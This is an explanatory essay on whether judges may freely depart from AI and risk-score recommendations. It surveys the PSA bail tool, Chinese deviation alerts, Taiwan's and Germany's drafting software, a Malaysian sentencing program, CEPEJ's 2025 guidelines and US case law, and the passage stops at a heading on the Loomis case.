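# The judge's right to depart from AI recommendations and the right of access to a judge

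## How automated advice reaches a judge

Courts in many countries use software that advises judges before they rule. Some programs estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another offence. Others find similar cases, summarise the file or draft the ruling. An output is a recommendation if it proposes all or part of an outcome.

Two legal safeguards apply to this practice. Under the right to depart from a recommendation, a judge may decide against it without being penalized or having to meet a special burden. The right of access to a judge lets the parties bring a dispute or criminal charge before a tribunal that can decide the matter in full. A tribunal is an independent and impartial body, set up by law, that makes binding decisions.

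Both safeguards rest on older ideas. Judicial discretion is a judge's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes, such as a fine or a short prison term. Judicial independence protects the judge from pressure by the government, the parties or more senior judges. An appeal is a request that a higher court correct the decision. Even with these protections in place, a judge may simply go along with the software, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

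Automated advice comes in four main forms: a score, a set of comparable cases, a text and, much more rarely, the decision itself.

### A risk score at a bail hearing

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge has to decide whether the accused will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give that judge a score from a risk assessment instrument, a formula that turns recorded facts such as age and past convictions into an estimate of future behaviour. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a prominent one. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. (APPR, or Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, is the initiative that helps courts to run the tool.)

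The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper, although APPR (2022) strictly forbids this, to avoid human error. Nine facts earn points towards three separate predictions: that the person will miss a court date, that police will arrest the person again before trial, and that they will do so for a violent offence. Take an invented case, a man of 21 whom police arrest for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one old conviction for a misdemeanor (a minor offence), and he missed a court date last year. The point tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him this result:

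| Recorded fact | His answer | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
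| Missed court date, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court date, earlier | No | 0 | – | – |
| Past sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last row comes from a second set of tables, which convert the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6. The third total yields only a "violence flag", which appears at 4 points.

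Small changes in the record can change these scores considerably. If the prosecutor had dropped the pending charge the day before the arrest, the man's new-arrest score would be 3 instead of 5, while his missed-court score would not change. If instead he had been two years older, his new-arrest score would be 4. A defendant with no history of violence can still receive the violence flag, because a current violent charge, a pending charge of any kind and a single conviction for shoplifting add up to the necessary 4 points.

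The weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, reports that most of the tools in use rely on older statistical methods of this sort, not machine learning. Their accuracy is middling. For six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, the review cites values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure called the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to, say, miss court than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the tools do better than chance but still rank about a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

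### From the arrest to the ruling

A pretrial assessor collects the defendant's record, and software calculates the scores. The assessor can correct factual errors but cannot change how much weight the software gives each fact. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* warns that a faulty link to a criminal-records database can produce wrong scores, which can lead to harmful release decisions.

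A local table, the Release Conditions Matrix, then assigns a level of release to each pair of missed-court and new-arrest scores, as agreed beforehand by county or state officials. In an APPR flow chart published by Fresno County, California, for example, scores of 1 and 2 lead to release on recognizance, meaning on a promise to return to court, and scores of 5 and 6 lead to release with pretrial services. APPR's guidance says that a properly built matrix has no cell for detention. It also advises against colouring the high-score cells red, because most people with the highest scores still come to court and are not arrested again.

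Once the matrix has attached a presumptive level of release to the scores, the judge is looking at a recommendation in the ordinary sense of the word. APPR insists that the assessment itself recommends neither release nor detention, which is a fair description of how the scores are calculated but less so of what the judge receives.

At the hearing, the prosecution and the defence should also have the scores and the answers for all nine factors, so the defence can object if a listed conviction belongs to somebody else. The judge typically also knows things the formula leaves out, including the strength of the evidence and the accused's job, housing and family ties, and may hear from the victim. The judge can order stricter or lighter conditions than the matrix suggests, or detention where state law allows it. A higher court may be able to review the order, under rules that differ from state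 to state. Nobody in the courtroom can change the points or the matrix, which other people set earlier without having met the accused.

Judges also receive scores of this kind at sentencing, where the use of a commercial tool named COMPAS led to the 2016 Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*.

### Similar cases and usual sentences

A tool that finds comparable cases looks more like a law library than an adviser. Chinese courts use a national system called Same Type Case Reference, which finds and analyses similar cases and can help to draft the judgment. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, attributes the system's spread to pressures of scale and a wish for uniform rulings. In Taiwan, the Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, launched an AI sentencing information system in February 2023 to accompany a new scheme of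 citizen judges.

A list of earlier cases influences a judge through the selection of cases, even though it contains no instructions. The software's criteria determine which cases count as alike, and a judge who sees twenty sentences of around two years will need a reason, at least a private one, for giving four years. Anchoring, the pull of a number seen before forming a view, works this way whether the number comes from a machine or a colleague.

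The pressure can also be institutional. In 2024, China's Supreme People's Court introduced a large AI model named FaXin, with a database of 320 million legal documents and other entries. Ferrari and colleagues report that the system sends an alert for supervisory review when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. The judge still signs the ruling and may still disagree, but a superior learns of it, which makes this a question of judicial independence rather than discretion.

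### Summaries and draft rulings

Court software has produced text for years without generative AI, which composes new prose. One example is Germany's Frauke, which people easily mistake for a chatbot. Its name abbreviates the German for "Frankfurt judgment configurator, electronic". Frankfurt tested it on mass litigation such as air passengers' lawsuits, which rose by 80 percent in Germany to 125,000 in 2023. The local court in Cologne alone received about 37,300 of them. According to a paper of the Landtag NRW, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Frauke analyses the parties' written submissions, extracts data from them and suggests text blocks for the judgment. *KI basierte Massenverarbitung in der Justiz* (2024), a set of slides by the supplier, IBM, places Frauke at the stage where the court decides, and a sister program, OLGA, at the earlier stage of sorting documents. A configurator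 like Frauke can pick the wrong paragraph or misread a flight number, but it cannot invent a precedent.

In August 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan announced a more ambitious plan, a trial of a generative program, built with the company Chunghwa Telecom, that drafts criminal judgments. Workload explains the interest, since criminal judges were handling nearly 60 cases a month, a quarter of them for drunk driving (Taipei Times, 2023). Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting* reports that the program would first cover drunk driving and assisting fraud, and stresses that judges would still determine the facts, the law and the sentence. Yet according to the account Welch relays in *Taiwan’s AI Courts + Taipei Meetup Sept 5*, the program's announced abilities included "automatically filling in the facts of the crime" and composing the reasons for the verdict. These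 two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because editing a finished statement of facts is a different job from writing one.

In late September the Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and others asked the Judicial Yuan to explain first how the program would assist judges and prevent errors and bias. *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents* (Liu, 2026), a Taiwanese master's thesis, records that the Judicial Yuan later suspended the program. Because the court system announced the program and then held it back, the case offers no evidence about how judges respond to such drafts.

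Some American judges have spoken publicly about how they use AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, has it build a timeline from the court filings before a hearing, a job that used to take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour. He sometimes has it draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, describes starting from a draft and adding facts and case law to it. Both men told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post report, that the tool does not decide how they rule. The order of work matters because a draft that comes before the decision proposes an outcome and is therefore a recommendation, rather than just help with writing.

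Summaries are harder to classify because they don't recommend a decision but still shape what the judge notices. They can also be wrong. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, had to correct filings that cited non-existent cases and attributed false quotations to plaintiffs. Lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors, which the judges attributed to a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

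### Software that issues the decision

In the fourth form, the program's output takes effect as the ruling. Solid examples from courts are scarce. Ferrari and colleagues list "robojudges" among the regional projects of Chinese courts, but the label does not show whether a human judge approves each result. In the United States, Wu found no court or vendor suggesting that a tool should take over the judge's role, and New York's court policy of October 2025 bars judges from using AI to make decisions that their ethical duties require them to make themselves.

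The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), likewise state that people must always have effective access to a human judge and that generative AI's outputs are never binding. The guidelines are soft law, meaning that they guide courts without binding them. A party cannot win a case merely by showing that a court ignored them, though judges may cite them and legislators may copy them. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It classifies systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk, which subjects them to strict requirements but does not prohibit them.

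### How many judges use such tools

The best figures on individual judges come from the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from 1,738 federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent had never used any.

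Most of this use is only indirectly connected to the ruling. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent, followed by document review at 15.5 percent. Only two judges, or 1.8 percent, said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and the same share said they used it to make decisions. Rodriguez, who co-wrote the survey and is one of Wu's interviewees, is plainly not typical.

The survey sampled judges at random, but 390 of them did not respond, and the margin of error of about 9 percentage points covers only chance variation in who was sampled. About 25 respondents used AI weekly or daily. If none of the judges who did not respond used it that often, the share in the whole sample would be 5 percent. That is an extreme assumption, and the bias could as easily run the other way if judges who use AI were reluctant to say so. Some answers also conflict, as fifteen judges who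 reported using a listed tool later answered that they did not use AI in their work. Judges may also not know whether their clerks use AI. Only six appeal court judges replied, so the results are weak evidence about appeal courts, and they are no direct evidence about state courts, where most American judges sit. The listed tools were chatbots and legal research products, so the survey does not measure the use of risk scores.

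In October 2025, CEPEJ surveyed members of its European Cyberjustice Network. It approached 43 states, and 46 percent of the 33 respondents confirmed that their courts used generative AI. Among these, 74 percent mentioned off-the-shelf products and 52 percent tailored ones; respondents could give both answers. The most common uses were summarising documents and other editorial help, and no respondent mentioned numerical estimates of case outcomes. Because the 46 percent is a share of respondents, not judges, a country with one small pilot can count the same as one where every court has a licence. Such a survey also would not reliably detect a judge who consults a chatbot privately.

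## The right to depart from a recommendation

A judge with full legal power to reject a recommendation may still find it easier to accept. Rejecting it can mean writing an extra page, answering to the president of the court or falling behind on the week's cases. The right to depart therefore consists of four freedoms: to decide otherwise, to do so without giving special reasons, to do so without consequences for career or workload, and not to receive the advice at all. Official texts often grant only one or two of these.

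### Four freedoms

The freedom to decide otherwise is the legal power to reach a different outcome from the one the AI recommends. A court policy that describes AI output as "not binding" or "for reference" grants only this freedom. Judicial independence does not guarantee it, because a legislature can bind an independent judge. If a statute makes life imprisonment the only sentence for murder, the judge has no choice of sentence, even though nobody is pressuring them. A legislature could try to make the output of a formula binding in the same way.

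Freedom from special reasons means that a judge need not explain why a ruling differs from what the software proposed. Most judges must still explain the ruling itself. A recommendation can be non-binding even where judges must explain departures from it, as in New Jersey. Judicial independence does not rule out such a duty, since giving reasons is ordinary court work and does not put any judge's post at risk.

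Freedom from consequences covers promotion, appraisal, discipline and the judge's time. It comes closest to judicial independence, but the classic guarantees of independence, such as secure tenure and a protected salary, mainly shield judges from governments. Pressure to follow software can come from inside the court, through a statistic on a manager's screen or a call from a senior colleague. It can also arise without anyone making a threat. If approving a draft ruling takes ten minutes and replacing it takes two hours, the judge has a reason to approve it.

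Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that Shenzhen judges averaged 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, with the help of an AI system. That is about three cases per working day, assuming 250 working days a year. A court that sets caseloads by how many cases judges can handle when they approve AI drafts discourages departures, which take longer, even if no rule forbids them. The Shenzhen figures are not evidence that judges there approve drafts they think are wrong.

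Freedom from the advice means that the judge may decline to see it. Neither judicial independence nor the phrase "not binding" implies this. An independent judge must still read the parties' briefs and, in many courts, a probation officer's report, however unhelpful. The argument for treating software differently rests on anchoring, since a number the judge has seen can pull the decision towards it and cannot be unseen. In fieldwork published by the European Chinese Law Research Hub, Chinese prosecutors who saw a sentencing tool's suggestion first found it very hard to deviate, even when the facts might have called for it. Prosecutors are not judges, and such fieldwork cannot measure how strong the pull is, but the same mechanism would apply to judges.

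The objection is that a judge who opts out of the advice also makes that choice for the parties. A defendant with the lowest possible risk score has good reason to want the judge to see it. And if one judge looks at the scores while a colleague does not, the procedure depends on which judge a defendant gets. Freedom from the advice is therefore the most disputable of the four.

### What CEPEJ adopted in December 2025

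The fullest official statement of the right is in paragraphs 55 to 60 of the guidelines on generative AI that CEPEJ adopted in December 2025. Under paragraphs 55 and 56, judges should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI. They keep exclusive responsibility for the result and should review the system's output thoroughly before using it.

Much court guidance elsewhere stops at about this point. In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* collects examples from around the world. Canadian judges may not delegate a decision to a law clerk or a computer program, judges in Hong Kong must make every decision personally, and judges in Delaware may not delegate their decision-making to approved generative AI. Such rules restrain judges who want to rely on the software, but they do little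 to help a judge who wants to reject its proposal and fears the consequences.

In paragraphs 57 to 60, CEPEJ treats both direct and indirect pressure to follow AI as a threat to judicial independence, and says judges should keep the right to opt out of receiving suggestions. Outputs are never binding, their use is never mandatory, and judges "shall not be required to specifically justify their departure" from them. Designers should not prioritize persuasiveness, and courts should eliminate any mechanism that obliges or presses judges to justify a departure. This goes further than a ban on legal duties, since it would also rule out a pop-up window that cannot be closed until the judge types a reason, even if no law required one.

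"Pressure" naturally covers a threat to a judge's promotion, but CEPEJ mentions neither careers nor caseloads here, and it has no rule on how much time a court must leave for rejecting a draft. It uses "shall" for the ban on special reasons but the softer "should" for the opt-out. Paragraph 43 casts further doubt on the opt-out. Under it, judges should not have to do anything to activate an AI system, and procedural law should determine its use in advance. If the law switches the tool on in every case, it is unclear what opting out would mean. Perhaps the law decides whether the tool runs and the judge decides whether to look at the output, but CEPEJ does not say so.

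The guidelines are also limited to generative AI, so they do not cover a risk score such as the PSA's. The reasoning about pressure, however, applies to a score at least as well as to generated text. In cases that involve prison, paragraph 37 limits generative AI to technical support, so in CEPEJ's view a generative program should not propose prison sentences.

The guidelines are soft law, so any binding force has to come from other instruments. CEPEJ describes them as practical advice for the authorities that run the courts and for judicial professionals. A member state that required judges to explain their departures from recommendations would not break a treaty for that reason alone. The nearest binding rule is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal. A lawyer could argue that a court breaches Article 6 when it presses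 judges to follow software, and could cite the guidelines as evidence of what independence now requires. But the lawyer would still have to show a breach of Article 6 itself.

Such texts may matter more as models for others to copy. The Victorian Law Reform Commission expects UNESCO's draft guidelines on AI in courts to influence practice around the world because nearly every state is a UNESCO member. CEPEJ has a smaller audience, but its paragraphs are specific enough for a court to copy into a contract with a software supplier, where they would bind the supplier.

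### Should a judge have to explain a departure?

The most debatable part of CEPEJ's position is its rule that judges need no special justification to depart from a recommendation, because there is a serious case for requiring one.

The case for requiring judges to give reasons when they depart from a recommendation starts from the premise that some departures are arbitrary. A judge may raise a sentence because the defendant was rude, or disregard a low risk score because of a hunch about the part of town the defendant comes from. Having to write down the reason will make some judges reconsider and will expose others. This is plausible, but it applies equally to agreement, since a judge can just as easily accept a high score because it confirms a prejudice. The premise therefore supports giving reasons for decisions generally, but it does not by itself justify a duty that applies only to departures.

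The argument from appeals has better evidence. A higher court has trouble correcting an error in reasoning that the judge never stated. In the case that led to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), a trial judge released a man although two PSA reports had recommended against it. Because the judge explained at the hearing why he did not rely on the reports, the justices could review each of his reasons and not only the outcome. They agreed that the report on the man's drug charges had wrongly counted an earlier shooting charge as "pending". They disagreed with his decision to count two old drug convictions as one, the little weight he seemed to give to nine missed court dates, and his doubts about an informant, which were premature at that stage. They sent the case back for a new decision.

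Courts have applied the same logic to recommendations from people. In a Florida juvenile case, the responsible department recommended a moderate-risk residential programme, but the judge sent the young person to a high-risk one without explaining why the milder programme would not be enough. Harris, writing for the appeal court, reversed the decision.

The last premise concerns consistency. If every judge starts from the same recommendation and must justify departing from it, sentences for similar offences should become more alike, whether or not the recommendation is good. A tool that overestimates the risk of 21-year-olds will lead to consistently harsh treatment of them, and judges who notice will have to write an explanation each time they correct for it.

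The argument against the duty to explain departures is that it discourages them. Judges are short of time, and departing from a recommendation means writing an extra paragraph. Some judges will therefore sometimes accept a recommendation that they think slightly wrong. Suppose that a judge with Shenzhen's caseload of 744 would on reflection depart in one case out of five, and that an explanation takes 15 minutes. The explanations would take about 37 hours a year, or nearly a working week. That total may be bearable, but the judge decides about each explanation separately, perhaps at the end of a long day, when the gain may be only the difference between a sentence of ten months and one of twelve.

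So the duty to give reasons will mostly suppress small departures, because a judge who thinks a recommendation is absurd will still write a paragraph explaining why. Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about these small departures. If they are mostly noise, such as the effects of mood, fatigue or the order of the day's hearings, discouraging them slightly makes sentencing fairer. If they mostly reflect facts that the formula leaves out, discouraging them removes what the judge is there to add. Studies of real courts offer some evidence on whether departures improve decisions.

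Karin Schwartz, a California judge, does not discuss duties to give reasons, but her argument suggests a different objection to them. Many legal questions have several lawful answers, because the law lists factors and leaves their weight to the court. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Schwartz (2026) uses the term "discretion flattening" for what happens when a polished analysis makes one of those answers look inevitable. In such cases "the weighing was the judging", and no algorithm could have found the correct weights because there were none. If she is right, a duty to explain why a sentence is not ten months gives that figure unwarranted authority. To the reply that a law clerk's persuasive memo has the same effect, she answers that people tend to trust analysis more when they think a machine produced it. That may be so, but the comparison still weakens the objection to a duty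 to explain, since courts such as Florida's already require reasons for departing from human advice.

Exposure and appeal are grounds for requiring a judge to give reasons that the parties can read in the ruling, but not for requiring a private explanation to a superior before the judge issues it, because no party sees that explanation and no appeal court can test it.

Several middle positions try to keep the benefits without placing the extra work only on judges who depart from the recommendation. One is to require reasons for every decision, whether or not it follows the recommendation. On the figures above, this raises the time required from 37 hours a year to 186. Disagreeing would still take more effort, because a judge who agrees can copy the factors listed with a risk score or the reasons in a draft ruling, while a judge who disagrees has to write new ones. After a few months, the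 explanations for agreement may well shrink to a standard sentence.

A court could instead have the judge note a provisional decision before looking at the recommendation, and give reasons only for changing it. Keeping the provisional decision would then take slightly less effort than changing it. Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, already works in roughly this order when he uses AI for drafting. The approach suits short decisions, such as bail or a sentence for a minor offence, much better than a 400-page commercial file, where the judge may need the AI's summary to form any view at all.

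Another option is to require reasons only for large departures. A judge could then impose ten months instead of twelve without explanation, but there would be disputes over what counts as large. A one-way duty would require reasons only for departures that leave the defendant worse off, as in the Florida case. This fits criminal law, where the state already carries the burden of proof, but makes no sense in a contract dispute, where any departure that hurts one side helps the other.

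Having judges decide before they see the recommendation seems the strongest option where a court has the resources for it. Requiring reasons for every outcome comes next, provided that somebody checks for boilerplate. CEPEJ's ban on requiring special reasons for a departure may be less absolute in practice. CEPEJ also gives parties the right to know which parts of a ruling AI assisted, and a defendant who learns that the software proposed ten months will ask the appeal court why he got twelve, so a careful trial judge will explain the difference in the ruling.

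### New Jersey's duty to explain

New Jersey's bail reform includes a duty to explain departures. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L.2014, Chapter 31* (2014), a court must decide on release within 48 hours after the defendant goes to jail, and must first consider the risk assessment and its recommendations. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021), if the court's order on the method or conditions of release is contrary to a recommendation in the risk assessment, the court "shall provide an explanation" in the document that authorises the release. This provision does not require an explanation from a judge who follows the recommendation.

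Read literally, the duty to explain applies only to orders that release somebody, because it is tied to the release document. In *Mercedes*, the New Jersey Supreme Court stated the duty without that limit, saying that a court that declines to follow a recommendation must explain its reasoning. The judge writes the explanation for the defendant and the public record, and does not have to persuade any official before departing from the recommendation.

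The case of the other defendant in the same decision, Hassan Travis, shows how much weight other rules can give a recommendation. Travis had no convictions, pending charges or missed court dates, and the PSA gave him the lowest score, 1 out of 6, on both scales. The recommendation was still against release, because New Jersey had added a local framework under which certain charges, including first-degree robbery, led to that recommendation whatever the scores were. A court rule allowed judges to treat such a recommendation as sufficient evidence for detention. The trial judge detained Travis and listed the recommendation among his grounds, along with the seriousness of the shooting and the fingerprint evidence.

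Together, the two rules favored following the recommendation, because a judge who followed it could rely on it as sufficient evidence, while a judge who rejected it had to explain why. In May 2018 the justices rewrote the court rule. A recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, where the statute itself presumes detention. Defendants whom judges had detained on such a recommendation alone could ask for a new hearing. Judges may still rely heavily on a recommendation as one factor among several, and they must still explain a departure from it.

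The court also reported that in 2017, the first year of the reform, judges heard 14,016 motions for detention and refused 5,973 of them, or 42.6 percent. New Jersey's judges were evidently willing to refuse prosecutors' requests, but this rate does not measure how often they departed from the PSA's recommendations. Prosecutors also sought detention in cases where the PSA recommended release, and did not seek it in every case where the PSA recommended against release.

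### Federal sentencing after *Booker*

US federal courts have used numerical recommendations for far longer, without AI. The federal sentencing guidelines, drafted by a commission and in force since 1987, are essentially a table. The seriousness of the offence determines the row, the defendant's criminal history determines the column, and the cell gives a range in months. For years, a statute made the range binding, with limited exceptions.

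*United States v. Booker* (2005) ended that. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offence on facts that allowed a sentence of at most about 22 years under the guidelines. The judge then found, on a lower standard of proof, that Booker had dealt a much larger quantity and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the bottom of the range to 30 years, which the judge imposed. The Supreme Court held that this violated the constitutional right to a jury trial, because facts that no jury had found had raised the maximum sentence. As a remedy, a different majority struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory. Since then, a judge must calculate the range and consider it, but may sentence outside it.

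*Booker* is therefore weak authority for a judge's right to depart. The constitutional right at stake belonged to the defendant, and the judge's freedom merely resulted from the remedy. The case does show that making a table non-binding can make an unlawful system lawful, even if the table itself stays the same.

The duty to give reasons combines several of the compromises described above. Section 3553(c) of the federal criminal code requires judges to state their reasons for every sentence in open court, and to give the specific reason in writing for a sentence outside the guideline range. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one. In *Rita v. United States*, decided the same year, it allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable. *Gall* forbids them to presume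 that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable, but a judge who wants to avoid reversal still has a reason to stay inside it.

### Chinese courts: opt-outs and alerts

On paper, Chinese judges have one of the broadest rights to depart from AI recommendations. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bars AI from deciding in the judge's place, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, and the person who decides is accountable. Every user may choose whether to use AI assistance and may stop at any time. This is close to CEPEJ's opt-out, which came three years later.

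Article 10 of the same document, in the part on judicial management, encourages courts to develop AI that warns of deviations from the usual standards of judgment. This is compatible with Article 5 if one considers who uses each tool. Judges use sentencing suggestions and can switch them off. Court leaders use deviation alerts, and the judge whose draft triggers an alert cannot switch it off. In the official English translation, Article 5 itself allows AI results to serve as a reference for supervision and management as well as adjudication.

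The Diplomat (2019) described some courts' attempts to develop an "abnormal judgment warning" for rulings that differ significantly from similar cases. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), which draws on fieldwork and document analysis, reports that alerts now react to drafts and that some platforms propose corrections automatically. Judges must justify the deviation to court leadership before they can proceed. An official of one provincial high court described the change to Luo as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* describes a platform in the city of Yibin that flags certain kinds of cases and sends a warning to a higher court. Someone there reviews the case and may then use the platform to guide the lower court.

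The supervision appears to be part of the purpose. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that China's digital courts are meant to reform how superiors supervise judges as well as to improve service to the public. Separately from the alerts, judges must search an official database of reference cases and rule in line with similar ones, according to the National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures*. In those cases, judges may not even be free to decide otherwise.

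Luo gives only a short summary and does not say how many courts use such alerts, how large a deviation triggers one or what happened to any judge who insisted on departing. The summary is consistent with what Ferrari and colleagues report about FaXin's alerts. Together the sources make it likely that judges in some Chinese courts must give special reasons for departing from a recommendation and may face consequences for doing so, but they do not show how often judges abandon a departure as a result.

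Official language reveals little of this. In March 2026 Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that AI in trials must keep an "assistive" role (*China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms*, Caixin Global, 2026), wording that CEPEJ could also have used. Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" hide very different practices in Chinese and common law courts, and "for reference" looks like another such term.

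### The sentencing tool in Sabah and Sarawak

In Malaysia, the right to depart rests on ordinary sentencing discretion. In February 2020, courts in the states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a tool that suggests sentences. It initially covered drug possession and rape and was intended to promote parity in sentencing, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* reports that the judiciary developed the tool with Sarawak Information Systems, and that officials describe it as a guide that should not replace human judgment.

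The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the first day the magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu used an AI sentencing program. After hearing both sides, the magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, opened the program on a screen in the courtroom and entered the weight of the drug and the accused's record, job, marital status and age. For a man with about 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, the program recommended nine months, with an "estimated probability" of 52.56 percent. She gave him nine months. If that figure means what it appears to mean, the probability of some other sentence was almost half, which is a fair reason to treat the recommendation as only a rough guide.

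On the same day, she departed from a recommendation by sentencing a 43-year-old father of seven to 12 months when the program had suggested 10, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. Gempak's *Malaysian Judiciary Makes History* reports that the charge concerned 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. He was already serving eight months for another drug offence, which may account for the difference. The two sentences were to run at the same time.

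His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected to the tool itself. He accepted that the court had discretion over whether to use it, but feared that the tool would affect the court's thinking. He also argued that its use breached the constitutional rights to liberty and equal treatment, a question that SoyaCincau (2020) expected to go to the High Court on appeal. The magistrate's departure from the software's recommendation added two months to the defendant's sentence, at least on paper. The right to depart protects the judge's judgment, and using it can help or harm a defendant.

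Two years later the legal basis was still weak. Ismail told BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) that the criminal procedure code did not provide for AI in court. By then the federal authorities were finishing a nationwide trial of the tools, and it was not entirely clear how courts would use them, according to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022). A judge there can probably depart from a recommendation, say little about it and leave the program closed. But no statute secures these freedoms, and the judiciary could change the practice without asking parliament.

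### Ten months or twelve

The Kota Kinabalu numbers can serve as a general case, in which a tool suggests 10 months and the judge, having heard both sides, thinks 12 is right. Every rule described here leaves the judge the power to impose 12, but the rules differ on what else the judge must do. The table applies New Jersey's bail rule to sentences by analogy and treats the federal range as if it were the tool's advice.

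| Rule | Must the judge take the advice into account? | Extra explanation for giving 12? | Who receives it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPEJ guidelines | No | No | – |
| New Jersey's bail rule | Yes | Yes, in the order itself | The defendant and any appeal court |
| Federal guidelines, range 8 to 14 months | Yes | No | – |
| Federal guidelines, range 4 to 10 months | Yes | Yes, specific and in writing | The parties and any appeal court |
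| Chinese opinions of 2022 | No | None in the text | – |
| Deviation alert as Luo describes it | In effect, once the alert appears | Yes, before the ruling | Court leadership |
| Sabah and Sarawak | Apparently not | No special duty reported | – |

The two federal rows come from neighbouring parts of the same table. For a first offender, the range is 4 to 10 months at offence level 9 and 8 to 14 months at level 11, so a two-point difference in the offence score can determine whether the judge must give a special explanation for a 12-month sentence. A range produces fewer small departures than a single number, because any sentence within it counts as agreement. If the Malaysian program had displayed "8 to 14 months", the magistrate would not have departed from its recommendation.

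Under CEPEJ's guidelines, the judge must still justify the 12-month sentence, but the ruling can cite the earlier conviction and the need for deterrence without mentioning the tool. In New Jersey the same reasons would probably be enough, as long as the judge adds that they are why the sentence exceeds the recommended 10 months. Adding this takes little effort when the court isn't busy. The main difference is what an appeal court can object to, because a New Jersey judge who omits this explanation has broken a statutory duty, even if 12 months is a sensible sentence.

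A judge who receives a deviation alert, by contrast, must persuade a superior before there is any ruling to appeal against. The court's managers control the threshold that determines whether a two-month departure sets off an alert. The defendant, who might have wanted to argue for 10, will not hear the judge's conversation with the superior.

Now suppose the judge thinks 8 months is right. New Jersey's duty still applies, since its wording covers any order contrary to the recommendation, lenient or harsh. As Luo describes it, an alert would not distinguish between the two either. Only a one-way duty would, by requiring the extra paragraph when the judge goes up to 12 months but not when the judge comes down to 8.

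## When a recommendation has become the decision

In Kota Kinabalu the program recommended nine months for the first defendant, and the magistrate imposed nine months. She may have weighed the drug, the record and the man's family herself and reached the same figure, or she may have simply adopted the program's. Nobody can tell which from the sentence or her signature.

Software decides a case, rather than assisting with it, to the extent that a different recommendation would have led the same judge to a different ruling. Suppose a program recommends nine months and the magistrate imposes nine. If she would have imposed 14 had the program recommended 14, the recommendation determined the sentence. If she would have imposed nine anyway, it only matched her own judgment. If she would have gone up to 11, it determined part of the sentence. Influence therefore comes in degrees, although the law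 usually requires a yes-or-no answer.

Nobody can rerun a hearing with a different AI output, so courts and lawmakers look for indirect signs that the recommendation has become the decision. They consider how much the output counted in the result (what one could call the weight test), whether the judge's stated reasons would still support the ruling without the output (the reasons test), or whether the judge could in practice have ruled the other way (the freedom test). The best-known American case relied mainly on the reasons test, and its European counterpart on the weight test.

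### The score at Eric Loomis's sentencing

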